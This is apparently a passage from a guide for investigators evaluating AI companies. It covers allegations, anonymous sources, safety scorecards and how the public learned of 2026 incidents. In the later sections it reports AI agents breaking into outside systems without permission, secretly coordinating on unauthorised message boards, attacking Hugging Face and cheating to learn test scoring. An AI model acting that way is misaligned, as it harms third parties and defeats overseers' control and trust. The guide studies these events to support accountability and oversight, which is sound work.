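Before publishing, an investigator should put every serious allegation to the company, with a deadline that allows time to look up the facts. The investigator should also send a separate request to anyone the story names or blames, as Kahn did with McGrew and Murati, because their interests may differ from the company's. Each request should seek facts that can be checked, such as the first and last day of a tester's access. The company might supply those dates, but it will answer a question like "Was testing adequate?" with a statement about its values.

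Companies often answer a different question from the one they were asked. In response to the Right to Warn letter, an OpenAI spokeswoman said the company was proud of its record of providing capable and safe systems and agreed that debate was crucial. Her statement didn't confirm or deny any specific claim. An investigator should ask once more about the specific point and, if the company still doesn't address it, report that.

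A flat denial should change the investigator's mind only a little. If a company would deny nine out of ten true allegations and every false one, a denial lowers the 92% in the earlier calculation to about 91%. Records that contradict the source should count for much more, and so should a detailed explanation that the investigator can verify. OpenAI's silence towards Kahn leaves a gap in the evidence, because his readers never learned how the company interpreted the pledge, but it is not an admission.

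A company's right to reply doesn't include a right to approve the draft, so an investigator can read out the facts and quotations that concern the company without sending it the text. METR agreed to a review of its post on GPT-5.6 Sol because OpenAI had shared sensitive information for the evaluation. An investigator who has promised the company nothing has no reason to do the same, though a warning from the company that a detail would help someone misuse a model is worth considering.

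If the company's reply indicates that the source was mistaken, the investigator should go back to the source before changing the story, because a company can also be wrong about its own tests. The published version should put the reply next to the claim it answers and present its strongest point fairly. In the testing-time story, for example, the paragraph that reports the fall from months to days should also mention automated testing.

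### Saying how sure the investigator is

Printing "92% likely" would make a string of guesses look like a measurement. It is more honest to match the wording to the evidence and show readers that evidence.

| What the investigator has | What to print |
|---|---|
| A document the company accepts as genuine | The fact, naming the document |
| Two people who each saw it, and no denial | The fact, "according to two people who worked on the tests" |
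| One person who saw it, and a denial | Who said it and how they knew, then the denial |
| Several people who heard it from colleagues | "Some employees believed", or nothing |
| Honest accounts that conflict | Both accounts, and the record that would settle the matter |

One sentence can contain claims that deserve different amounts of confidence. "OpenAI rushed its tests to beat competitors" combines a length of time, a judgement and a motive. A careful version of the o3 case would separate them:

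METR tested earlier versions of o3 and o4-mini over 15 days, according to OpenAI. Eight people told the Financial Times that the company had cut testing from months to days. OpenAI says automation has made its tests more efficient. We found no public record of how long the other outside testers had.

Words such as "likely" are fine if the next sentence gives the reason. The investigator should also say what would change the conclusion, such as a log showing that another tester had two months.

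### Describing a source without identifying them

Readers need to know how an unnamed source knows something, why the source is unnamed, and whether the source stands to gain. Kahn explained that his sources feared losing their jobs, their vested shares, or both, so readers could infer that some of them probably had money at stake in OpenAI's success. His description of them as familiar with the team's work was less useful, since it could apply to a researcher who saw the budget or a friend who heard about it.

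That vagueness may have been necessary to protect the source. The team had about 25 people left when OpenAI disbanded it, so calling the source "a member of the team" would have left the company with few people to suspect.

The investigator should count how many people fit a description of a source before using it. Suppose 40 people worked on a model's evaluation and 12 have since left, three of them in the spring. "A person who worked on the evaluation" fits all 40. "A former member of the evaluation team" fits 12, and adding "who left in the spring" reduces that to three. If the departure date matters only because it shows the person was there during the tests, "who worked on the tests as they took place" tells readers the same thing and narrows the list much less.

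A company may also be able to identify a source by combining "a former researcher" in one article with "a person who worked in the London office" in the next, if the quotations make it obvious that they are the same person. Using one description throughout avoids this. It also prevents readers from counting one source as two, the false corroboration that the investigator worked to rule out.

A description of a source may be vague, but it must not be false. Calling a contractor an employee, or a man "she", might mislead the company's security team, but it would also mislead readers. The investigator can use "they" to conceal the source's sex without saying anything false. If no truthful description is both safe and informative, the investigator can treat the source's account as a lead and look for a document or a second person to cite instead.

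## Turning the evidence into grades

A scorecard reduces evidence about dozens of practices to one number or letter that people can compare. Its designers can weigh the evidence with a fixed rubric or a panel of experts. A fixed rubric sets every criterion and its weight in advance, so two people who apply it to the same evidence should reach similar scores. Experts on a panel decide for themselves how much each part of the evidence matters.

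### The case for each method

Readers can check the arithmetic behind a rubric's grade, which they can't do with an expert's overall impression. The Future of Life Institute uses a rubric inside its AI Safety Index to score whistleblowing policies. It scored each company from 0 to 10 on 29 items, such as whether staff can report anonymously, then averaged the items within five groups and averaged the groups. Google's four scores for AI-specific provisions are all 10, but the institute gives the group a 9. If the four scores are right, Google's total should be 5.8 instead of 5.6, which would put it in first place, ahead of Anthropic's 5.7. The mistake may instead be in one of the 10s.

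With a rubric, companies can also see what would raise their scores, and readers can compare results from different years. Stelling and colleagues, who scored twelve safety frameworks for SaferAI, keep their method fixed so that they can track each company over time. They publish their weights, so a reader who thinks governance should count for more can recalculate the results.

A rubric covers only what its designers thought of, and averaging lets good marks make up for a fatal flaw. If a company sets excellent danger thresholds but lets its executives ignore them, it might get half marks on a rubric, while an expert could reasonably conclude that the thresholds offer very little protection.

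The index has examples of this. Meta's whistleblowing policy scored 4.7 on the rubric, not far behind OpenAI's 5.4, but reviewers marked Meta down because it was enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. In the domain on current harms, where four of the nine indicators are safety benchmarks, reviewers criticised xAI over reports that people had used its Grok chatbot to make sexual images of minors. xAI got an F, and few people would want a good benchmark result to offset those reports.

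Experts can also judge questions that have no agreed answer. The Future of Life Institute did not know whether a Chinese company is more likely to follow a draft standard than an American company is to keep a voluntary promise. It described the Chinese rules to its reviewers and let them decide, whereas the designers of a rubric would have had to pick a number.

A rubric is better for establishing whether a policy exists or has changed, while an expert panel is better for judging whether the policy is adequate. An investigator can use both by publishing the rubric scores and then asking the experts to explain each adjustment in writing.

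### How the institute's panel grades

For the summer 2026 edition, the institute sorted the evidence on its 37 indicators into six domains and sent it to seven reviewers, who gave each company a letter grade in each domain, following a short description of each grade. In governance, for example, a B means defined roles with "minor gaps in enforcement or transparency", and an F means no credible accountability.

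Some reviewers did not grade every domain, and each could weigh the indicators within a domain as they wished. The institute averaged their grades to get each domain's score, then averaged the six domain scores to get the overall one. The institute has to take the companies' reports as true, so the averages are no more reliable than those reports.

The institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, which may help them be frank about companies they deal with professionally but also prevents readers from checking for bias. The institute says it chose panel members with no conflicts of interest. One of them, Sneha Revanur, founded and leads Encode, the advocacy group that OpenAI subpoenaed in 2025. That doesn't show she graded OpenAI unfairly, but readers can't work out what OpenAI would have scored without her. The institute could solve much of this problem by publishing the highest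 and lowest grade in each domain without naming the reviewers.

### Checking the arithmetic

The institute converts letters to numbers on the American grade-point scale, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F. Anthropic got C+, B-, B-, D+, B and B+, which average:

(2.3 + 2.7 + 2.7 + 1.3 + 3.0 + 3.3) ÷ 6 = 2.55

For all nine companies, averaging the printed domain grades gives a figure below the published score, because the institute averages the unrounded domain scores and appears to round down when it prints a letter. Anthropic's published score of 2.66 is closer to a B- (2.7) than to a C+ (2.3), but the institute prints C+. xAI's 0.65 is just below a D- (0.7), and the institute prints F.

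OpenAI's letter grades (C+, C, C+, D+, C and B-) average 2.10, but its published score is 2.28. The institute's scorecard gives OpenAI a C, which matches rounding 2.28 down, while the institute's written summary of the results gives it a C+, which matches rounding to the nearest grade.

Someone who thinks existential safety (a company's preparation for extreme risks from future AI) matters most might count that domain twice. Anthropic's average would then fall from 2.55 to 2.37, and OpenAI's from 2.10 to 1.99.

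| Company | Published score | Average of the six letters | Existential safety counted twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 2.55 | 2.37 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 2.10 | 1.99 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 1.95 | 1.81 |
| Meta | 1.32 | 1.05 | 0.90 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | 0.57 | 0.49 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| xAI | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.10 |

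Counting existential safety twice changes no company's rank. With these letter grades, no choice of domain weights could reverse the order of the top four, because Anthropic does at least as well as OpenAI in every domain, OpenAI at least as well as Google DeepMind, and Google DeepMind better than Meta. Alibaba Cloud would overtake Meta only if current harms counted more than three times as much as each of the other domains. So people who accept the grades within each domain can agree on the order at the top even if they disagree about which domains matter most.

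The order is much less certain lower in the ranking. Z.ai is 0.01 ahead of Alibaba Cloud on the published scores but behind it on the letter grades. If one of four reviewers grading a domain gave Z.ai a D- instead of a D, its score would drop by 0.075 in that domain and by 0.0125 overall, about the size of the gap. It would be more honest to call the two companies tied.

Small changes over time deserve the same caution. The Future of Life Institute gave OpenAI a score of 2.31 in winter 2025, so the company's fall from C+ to C was a drop of 0.03. If one reviewer in four lowered the grade for one domain by a full letter, that would be enough to cause it.

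Of the eight companies in both editions, all but Meta scored lower in summer. The companies may have got worse, but two reviewers had also left the panel, a new one had joined, and the institute had added indicators on military use and serious incidents. The published grades don't show how much each change contributed.

The averages also hide specific claims that an investigator can check. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all got a C+ for risk assessment, and external testing before release is one of six indicators in that domain. To find out whether independent experts had enough time and access, a reader has to read the evidence behind the grade.

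### Why scorecards disagree

Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. They report that AI Lab Watch, Zach Stein-Perlman's watchdog site, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. The matching 20% scores are a coincidence because the scales differ, but the reversed order of the companies still needs explaining.

The two projects' grades differ mostly because they assessed different things. SaferAI scored only the text of each company's framework. In its framework, Meta describes concrete ways a catastrophe might happen and makes detailed promises to monitor models after release, while Google DeepMind more often leaves itself a choice, with phrases like "may be updated if deemed necessary". AI Lab Watch also considered what companies had done, including their safety research. The Future of Life Institute, which extended AI Lab Watch's list of research papers relevant to extreme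 risks, counts 40 from Google DeepMind since 2023 and nine from Meta. A company can write a specific policy and publish little research, so both scorecards could be right.

Meta's lead on SaferAI's scorecard is also tiny. SaferAI weights the four parts of a framework equally.

| Part of the framework | Meta | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 23% | 22% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 27% | 21% |
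| Risk treatment | 20% | 27% |
| Risk governance | 15% | 12% |
| Average, equal weights | 21.25% | 20.5% |
| Average, risk treatment counted twice | 21% | 21.8% |

A reader who cares most about security and safeguards, which come under risk treatment, could therefore rank Google DeepMind first while accepting every score.

Grades also depend on the scoring method. For its domain on safety frameworks, the Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and drew on its evidence, but had its own panel do the scoring. The panel gave Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C-, whereas SaferAI had ranked Meta higher. Meta had published a new version of its framework between the two assessments, so this isn't a clean comparison of panels and rubrics. But the new version was fuller, so it probably doesn't explain why Meta came out behind.

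When two scorecards disagree, an investigator should compare what they cover, when their evidence dates from and how they weight their criteria before deciding that one is wrong. Quoting only the scorecard that suits the argument can easily mislead readers. An investigator can accurately write that SaferAI rates Meta's written framework slightly above Google DeepMind's, but not that SaferAI found Meta to be safer.

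### Scoring missing evidence

Outsiders seldom have evidence on every item for every company. Suppose an investigator scores external testing on five items, each out of 10. Company A discloses only three, which earn 8, 6 and 4. Company B discloses all five and earns 5 on each.

| Treatment of the two unknown items | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Score them as zero | 3.6 | 5.0 |
| Leave them out | 6.0 | 5.0 |
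| Give the possible range | 3.6 to 7.6 | 5.0 |

Leaving out the unknown items could let Company A win by hiding whatever it does badly. A range is the most accurate option, but it often won't produce the ranking that many readers want from a scorecard.

A zero for missing information is fair when the score measures disclosure, as in Stanford's transparency index, or the text of a document, as when Stelling and colleagues score a framework. The Future of Life Institute's whistleblowing rubric also gives zero where it has no information, but the institute presents the result as a measure of the quality of a company's policy. Mistral scored 0.5 out of 10. It says it has a formal whistleblower policy, but outsiders can't read the policy to judge how good it is. The score is therefore a reasonable measure of how much Mistral has disclosed, but not of how well it protects its staff.

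The institute gave its reviewers no grade for "unknown", and they disagreed about how to treat missing information. On governance at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, some found little to evaluate, while others pointed out that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers there. Both observations are true, but the absence of reports is weak evidence when few employees speak publicly and few journalists are asking. A simple improvement would be to print beside each grade the share of indicators for which the institute had any evidence.

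Answering the institute's survey is itself an indicator, which complicates this further. With equal weights throughout, an A on that indicator would add about 0.07 to a company's overall score, several times the gap between Z.ai, which answered, and Alibaba Cloud, which didn't. Z.ai's chief executive also signed the institute's statement on superintelligence, and signing it is another indicator. So Z.ai may owe its fifth place to its dealings with the institute rather than to anything it does about safety, but nobody outside the panel can tell whether it does.

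A company can also earn points for old answers. xAI did not answer the summer survey, but the institute reused its winter answers about whistleblowing, and the company scored 1.0. Reusing the answers is fairer than disregarding them, as long as readers can see the date.

### Whether grades change what companies do

Stelling and colleagues describe several ways public assessment might help. If one company makes a promise, others find it harder to call it impractical. A company that wants to recruit talented staff or stay on good terms with regulators may want to avoid a bad score. Detailed scores also show sympathetic employees what to ask for. But the team warns that assessment may encourage companies to make strong promises mainly for their reputations.

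Comparing the institute's two latest editions is one way to look for such effects.

| Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic had promised to publish its whistleblowing policy | Published | The promise itself; California's SB 53, in force since January |
| The institute urged Meta to complete the survey | Completed | New AI leadership |
| It urged Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind to make their danger thresholds measurable | It made the same request again | |
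| It urged DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud to publish a safety framework | Neither had | |
| It urged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to lobby less against state AI safety laws | OpenAI endorsed Illinois's SB 315; a trade group that includes Google opposed it | OpenAI wanted states to share a common baseline |

The two clear successes both involved disclosure and took little effort, as one would expect if grades had a small effect. The Future of Life Institute introduces its recommendations as ways for companies to "improve their future scores with relatively modest effort". But the same pattern could appear if grades had no effect, because new laws in California and the EU were pushing companies towards disclosure in the same months. California's SB 53 doesn't require companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, though, so another pressure, possibly the index, may have influenced Anthropic.

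Companies' retreat from pause commitments is evidence on the other side. Anthropic dropped its pledge two months after getting the highest score in winter 2025, and the Future of Life Institute found similar retreats at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. The institute reported that Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the panel, complained that companies had "backed away from earlier commitments" to release systems only with appropriate safety measures.

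Grades didn't prevent the retreat, but companies might have weakened their pledges sooner or further without the grades. The retreat also doesn't show that grading caused it, although a company that expects criticism for breaking promises has a reason to make fewer of them. Competition is a more obvious cause, because several of the new pledges depend on what competitors do.

The grades gave companies little reason to keep their pledges. Between the two editions, Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from C+ to B-, and Meta's from D+ to C-. OpenAI's stayed at C+, and only Google DeepMind's fell, from C+ to C. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", but the panel also judged the company's framework the most detailed, with outside reviews of its risk reports. Anthropic's overall score fell by only 0.01, so an executive who looked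 only at the scorecard would have seen almost no penalty for dropping the pledge. An investigator who thinks some commitments matter more than the rest could cap a company's grade when it abandons one of them.

To tell whether the index caused a change or only came before it, an investigator would need to compare companies the institute grades with companies it doesn't. Amazon, Microsoft and NVIDIA are ungraded, though they have published frameworks that SaferAI scores. If the companies in the index started publishing whistleblowing policies sooner than those three, that would be weak evidence that the index helped, because the institute chooses the companies with the most capable models, and they also face the most pressure from everyone else. It would be better to ask people inside a company who worked on a new policy when they started, who asked for it, and whether anyone mentioned the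 grade.

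## What outsiders learned late in 2026

In 2026, AI agents run by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI entered other organisations' computer systems without permission. These incidents are a useful test of documents, surveys and insiders as sources, because investigators can compare when each break-in happened with when outsiders learned of it.

| Incident | Happened | Outsiders learned | Delay | Who revealed it |
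|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first test breach | January | September 9 | More than seven months | Anthropic |
| Three more Anthropic test breaches | From April | July 30 | Three to four months for the earliest | Anthropic |
| Google's incident | May | About September 19 | About four months | The Wall Street Journal, after which Google confirmed it |
| OpenAI's access to an Australian Medicare portal | June 18 | September 10 | 84 days | OpenAI, to the Australian government |
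| OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 16 | Three days from the end of the attack | Hugging Face |

The delay for the Medicare portal covers only the time until OpenAI told the government, so the public may have waited longer. The only quick disclosure came from a victim, Hugging Face, which could report a break-in without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI acknowledged its models' role on July 21.

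Anthropic's models were doing hacking exercises in test environments that had internet access by mistake. Anthropic explains in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that it began searching its records on July 23 because of OpenAI's announcement, and had found three incidents by the next day. It published them six days later. Almost all of the delay between the incidents and their publication came before Anthropic knew about them, and a two-day search could have found them much earlier.

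According to The Standard's *Anthropic discloses fourth AI model hacking incident during testing*, OpenAI knew that its agents had hijacked a German-language wiki and a number of other sites, but chose not to disclose this until Reuters reported it. Investigators should ask a company when it noticed an incident and when it first told anyone outside, because a long delay in disclosing a known incident is much harder to excuse than a delay in noticing one.

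The table is probably incomplete. On August 4, UK AISI reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during the institute's own testing, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* acknowledges. In November, California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The figure of 80 is the state's allegation and depends on what it counts as an incident. If the case goes to trial, the exhibits may show whether the figure is right.

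### Which source could have found them sooner

The Future of Life Institute's summer AI Safety Index used evidence up to June 3. Anthropic's models had already broken into outside systems in January and April, and Google's incident had also happened, but the index's indicator on serious incidents could cover only disclosed ones. None of these breaches was public by mid-July, so a cut-off then would have missed them too. Anthropic received the highest grade from reviewers who could not have known about them.

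A better survey might not have helped either, at least with Anthropic. When the institute sent its questions on April 20, the January breach had already happened, but Anthropic didn't find it until August. If the institute had asked whether any model had entered an outside system, Anthropic could honestly have said no. A more useful question would have been whether the company had searched its test records for such cases, and how many records it had searched.

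The number of records matters because even a large search can miss things. Anthropic's July review used an AI agent to search 141,006 test runs. It missed a set of transcripts from runs that turned out to have internet access, including those of the January breach. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first scan flagged, and reported no further cases that were as serious.

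If, as Anthropic says, nobody there knew about the breaches, insiders couldn't have told an interviewer about them. Insiders at OpenAI may have known more. After the Hugging Face attack, several OpenAI researchers told METR that the models behind it had tended to set up improvised, unauthorised message boards since at least May. If staff noticed this at the time, an interviewer could have learned of a warning sign two months before the attack. But the researchers may have worked it out later from old records.

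Desk research was most likely to uncover an incident when an agent left something in public. One of Anthropic's models published harmful code on a public software registry, whose security system removed it after about an hour. Someone studying the registry could have found the code, but would have struggled to connect it to Anthropic. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by July 30 had not noticed the intrusions.

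Testers' reports would not have revealed Anthropic's breaches, because the tester was involved in them. One outside firm had built all four exercises. In July, Anthropic named the firm as Irregular, which also tests models for OpenAI, and said that neither it nor Irregular had known about the internet connection. An investigator who counts outside testers as a safeguard should also ask how they contain the models they test.

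The attack on Hugging Face also exposes a gap in the claim that independent experts had enough time and access to test a model before its release. METR estimates that about 95% of the agents were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, so pre-release testing would not have covered it. The remaining 5% or so were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR had tested with good access a few weeks earlier. METR had often seen the model cheat, but that was far from predicting that hundreds of agents would attack another company together. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it hopes to do the earlier testing itself, but METR's 95% estimate supports the argument.

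### Six days at OpenAI

METR investigated the Hugging Face attack with OpenAI's co-operation and published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on August 26, six weeks after the attack. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. They had planned to stay for two, but OpenAI invited them back twice.

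| METR had | METR did not have |
|---|---|
| About 1,300 records of what individual agents did, with their raw reasoning | Any use of the main model involved, which OpenAI had withdrawn from its own researchers too |
| More than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged | Direct access to OpenAI's data systems, so it had to request each set of records |
| Conversations with nine OpenAI researchers | Permission to assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the break-in or the planned fixes |
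| Free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000 | Payment |

The two sides agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, how they reasoned and whether they tried to conceal their actions. Six resembled questions METR had already proposed for such investigations. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was whether the test's design had contributed to the behaviour.

METR found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had communicated through an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. They seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. Hugging Face could see the intrusion on its own systems, but only OpenAI had the agents' reasoning.

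The extra visits improved the evidence. METR first worked with about 285 records, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of intrusion. Such a sample is good for studying how agents attacked but poor for estimating how many took part. METR asked how OpenAI had chosen the records and pointed out gaps in them. On the last visit, OpenAI supplied almost 1,200 records of agents that had used the message board, whether or not they had attacked anyone.

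METR had far too much material to read in six days, so it gave most of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. These agents missed a large amount of data in an early draft of one figure and invented differences between two sets of records. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. METR checked what it could and did not catch the model lying, but wrote that it could not rule this out. The counts of agents and messages are therefore more reliable than the report's account of why particular agents acted as they did.

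OpenAI could redact anything that was not already public, but had agreed at the outset that METR could describe the scope and terms of the work. It limited METR to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, so METR paraphrased other passages and marked the paraphrases. METR also stated on the first page that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report said so. Any investigator who accepts a company's right to redact should ask for the right to publish a statement like this, because otherwise readers can't tell a complete report from one missing important findings.

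### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR has done longer work with Anthropic's internal material. For a 2025 review of the company's report on the risk of its models committing sabotage, METR received the unredacted report, an internal team's critique of it and sample data from the company's tests. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed two drafts of a later sabotage report and expected Anthropic to update the public version to resemble the second draft. Desk researchers can compare published versions of a document but rarely see the drafts an outside reviewer has commented on.

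Outsiders learned the most from METR's report of November 5, which drew on about 11 weeks of internal data, according to ETV Bharat. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models roughly twice as fast as a year earlier, at least on well-specified tasks. It also compared the public version of Anthropic's August risk report with the private version and other unpublished data, and found that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration", which someone with only that version could not have discovered.

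However, readers have to take much of the report on trust because of Anthropic's redactions. METR said the company had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative from a full report of about 100 pages. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the central estimate as 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The published evidence includes self-assessments by staff using the most capable internal model, who rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That figure came from interviews and informal Slack polls, so it is weak evidence about actual output.

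Giving outsiders access can also uncover problems before they have read anything. Anthropic found the transcripts containing the January breach while gathering records for METR's separate investigation of its test breaches. In September, Anthropic described an initial eight-week agreement for that investigation. The agreement gives METR records from beyond the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information with METR.

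The same post corrected the first explanation Anthropic had given, six weeks earlier. In July, the company had called the breaches closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It now thinks the models tended to dismiss good evidence that the internet was real, and took reckless actions to finish their tasks. It also regrets making strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said they were. A company's first account of an incident is good evidence that the incident happened, but the cause may take much longer to establish.

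### Levels of assurance

"Independent review" can mean anything from reading a company's summary to working inside the company for months. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence a review can support.

- AAL-1 is the best of existing practice in the industry. Reviewers rely heavily on information from the company, and can speak mainly about a particular system. The paper recommends this level for frontier AI in general.
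- AAL-2 requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at risks across the company. The paper recommends it as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
- AAL-3 and AAL-4 would have reviewers take progressively less for granted. At AAL-4, they could rule out significant deception by the company. The paper considers neither level feasible yet, and calls for research and pilot projects to change that.

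METR's work on the Hugging Face attack had some features of AAL-2, such as internal records and staff interviews. But it covered only one incident and left out the company's safeguards and response. METR also often had to rely on what OpenAI told it, for example that the records were unredacted, though it saw no sign that they weren't. The work probably falls short of AAL-2, even though METR learned things that most reviewers never see.

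Brundage and colleagues also want audits to cover matters such as internal use of models, information security and how the company makes safety decisions. They argue that a finding should lapse when the facts behind it change, which can happen within days for an AI system. Readers would therefore need to know the date of a review to judge whether its conclusion still holds.

The paper recommends that auditors protect their independence by disclosing financial ties and waiting before they move between auditing and industry jobs. Standard terms would stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. Several of the paper's many authors work at METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that would probably do the auditing, so they have a professional interest in more auditing. But the proposed restrictions would also apply to their own employers, which makes the proposal more credible.

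### Embedded evaluators

On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, and Sam Altman soon pledged the same for OpenAI. Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". But both companies were still seeking strict control over publication as of October 5, according to two unnamed people cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*.

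Anthropic told Reuters that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would decide what to publish, but that it reserved the right to approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted to redact only confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. Anthropic's policy for new evaluators is hard to reconcile with Amodei's promise, because a right to approve a report is editorial control.

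By October 15, Anthropic had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic also named SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators and was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. It says evaluators shouldn't own equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic's business, but the two companies' joint business group gives it a stake in Anthropic's success.

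OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on November 16.

- Apollo Research will have six people inside the company for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says they will investigate whether models try to subvert their own alignment or the company's control over them, during training, tests and internal use.
- Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of on-site work on how well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception.
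- METR will assess alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward).
- Goodfire will analyse models during training. It will publish findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, which makes it more like a consultant than an auditor.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but argued that the arrangement does not meet Altman's pledge. The published terms support his argument. Apollo has "scoped rules of access", and ITPro quotes OpenAI as saying that assessors get "some of the same internal resources" as its researchers, depending on what each evaluation needs. Employees don't see everything either, but they usually stay longer than four months and can come across problems nobody asked them to look for.

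Apollo Research secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove specific safety claims by developers. It also warns that the evaluations may achieve little if they have little influence on a company's decisions. Readers can judge the pilots by asking which claim the evaluators tested and what the company did after learning the result.

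### What access costs

METR was unusually frank about the pressure it faced at OpenAI. It wrote in a footnote that reporting on such an incident might discourage developers from inviting outsiders again, and that this concern affected its judgement calls during drafting and redaction. It also changed some of the report's emphasis and tone after feedback from OpenAI. METR stands by its conclusions, and nothing in the report suggests that it changed any numbers. But its praise for OpenAI's openness probably deserves less weight than its count of agents.

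Money creates a similar pressure. Even without a fee, METR could hardly have analysed the records without $400,000 worth of free computing from OpenAI. Expertise can also create ties. Apollo has worked with OpenAI to test training methods meant to stop models from secretly working against their developers, and will now look for that behaviour in OpenAI's models. The earlier work makes Apollo well qualified, but Apollo may also find it awkward to report that the methods failed.

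METR is now working inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. Its reports on the two companies may share any blind spot it has, so agreement between them would be weaker corroboration than two separate evaluators could provide. Companies worry that evaluators will carry secrets to a competitor. Reuters reports that the measures under discussion included having company employees watch evaluators work, and barring an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Having an employee in the room could make it harder for other staff to speak frankly.

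Staff at OpenAI may already have reason to be careful when they talk to outside evaluators. In October, OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they had been dismissed over how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI disputed this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones. Access to staff is less useful to an evaluator if the staff are afraid to answer. A written agreement can reduce that fear by stating that employees may share confidential information, as Anthropic's agreement with METR does.

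Access still seems worth these drawbacks when evaluators can disclose their terms and the limits of what they saw. METR's criticism of Anthropic's risk report shows that an evaluator who depends on a company's co-operation can still publish unwelcome findings. But the companies decide whom to invite and what to show them, whereas an airline can't choose which government investigators examine a crash. Outsiders without access agreements are therefore also necessary. Reporters revealed Google's incident and the hijacked wiki, and neither company had a right to redact their stories.
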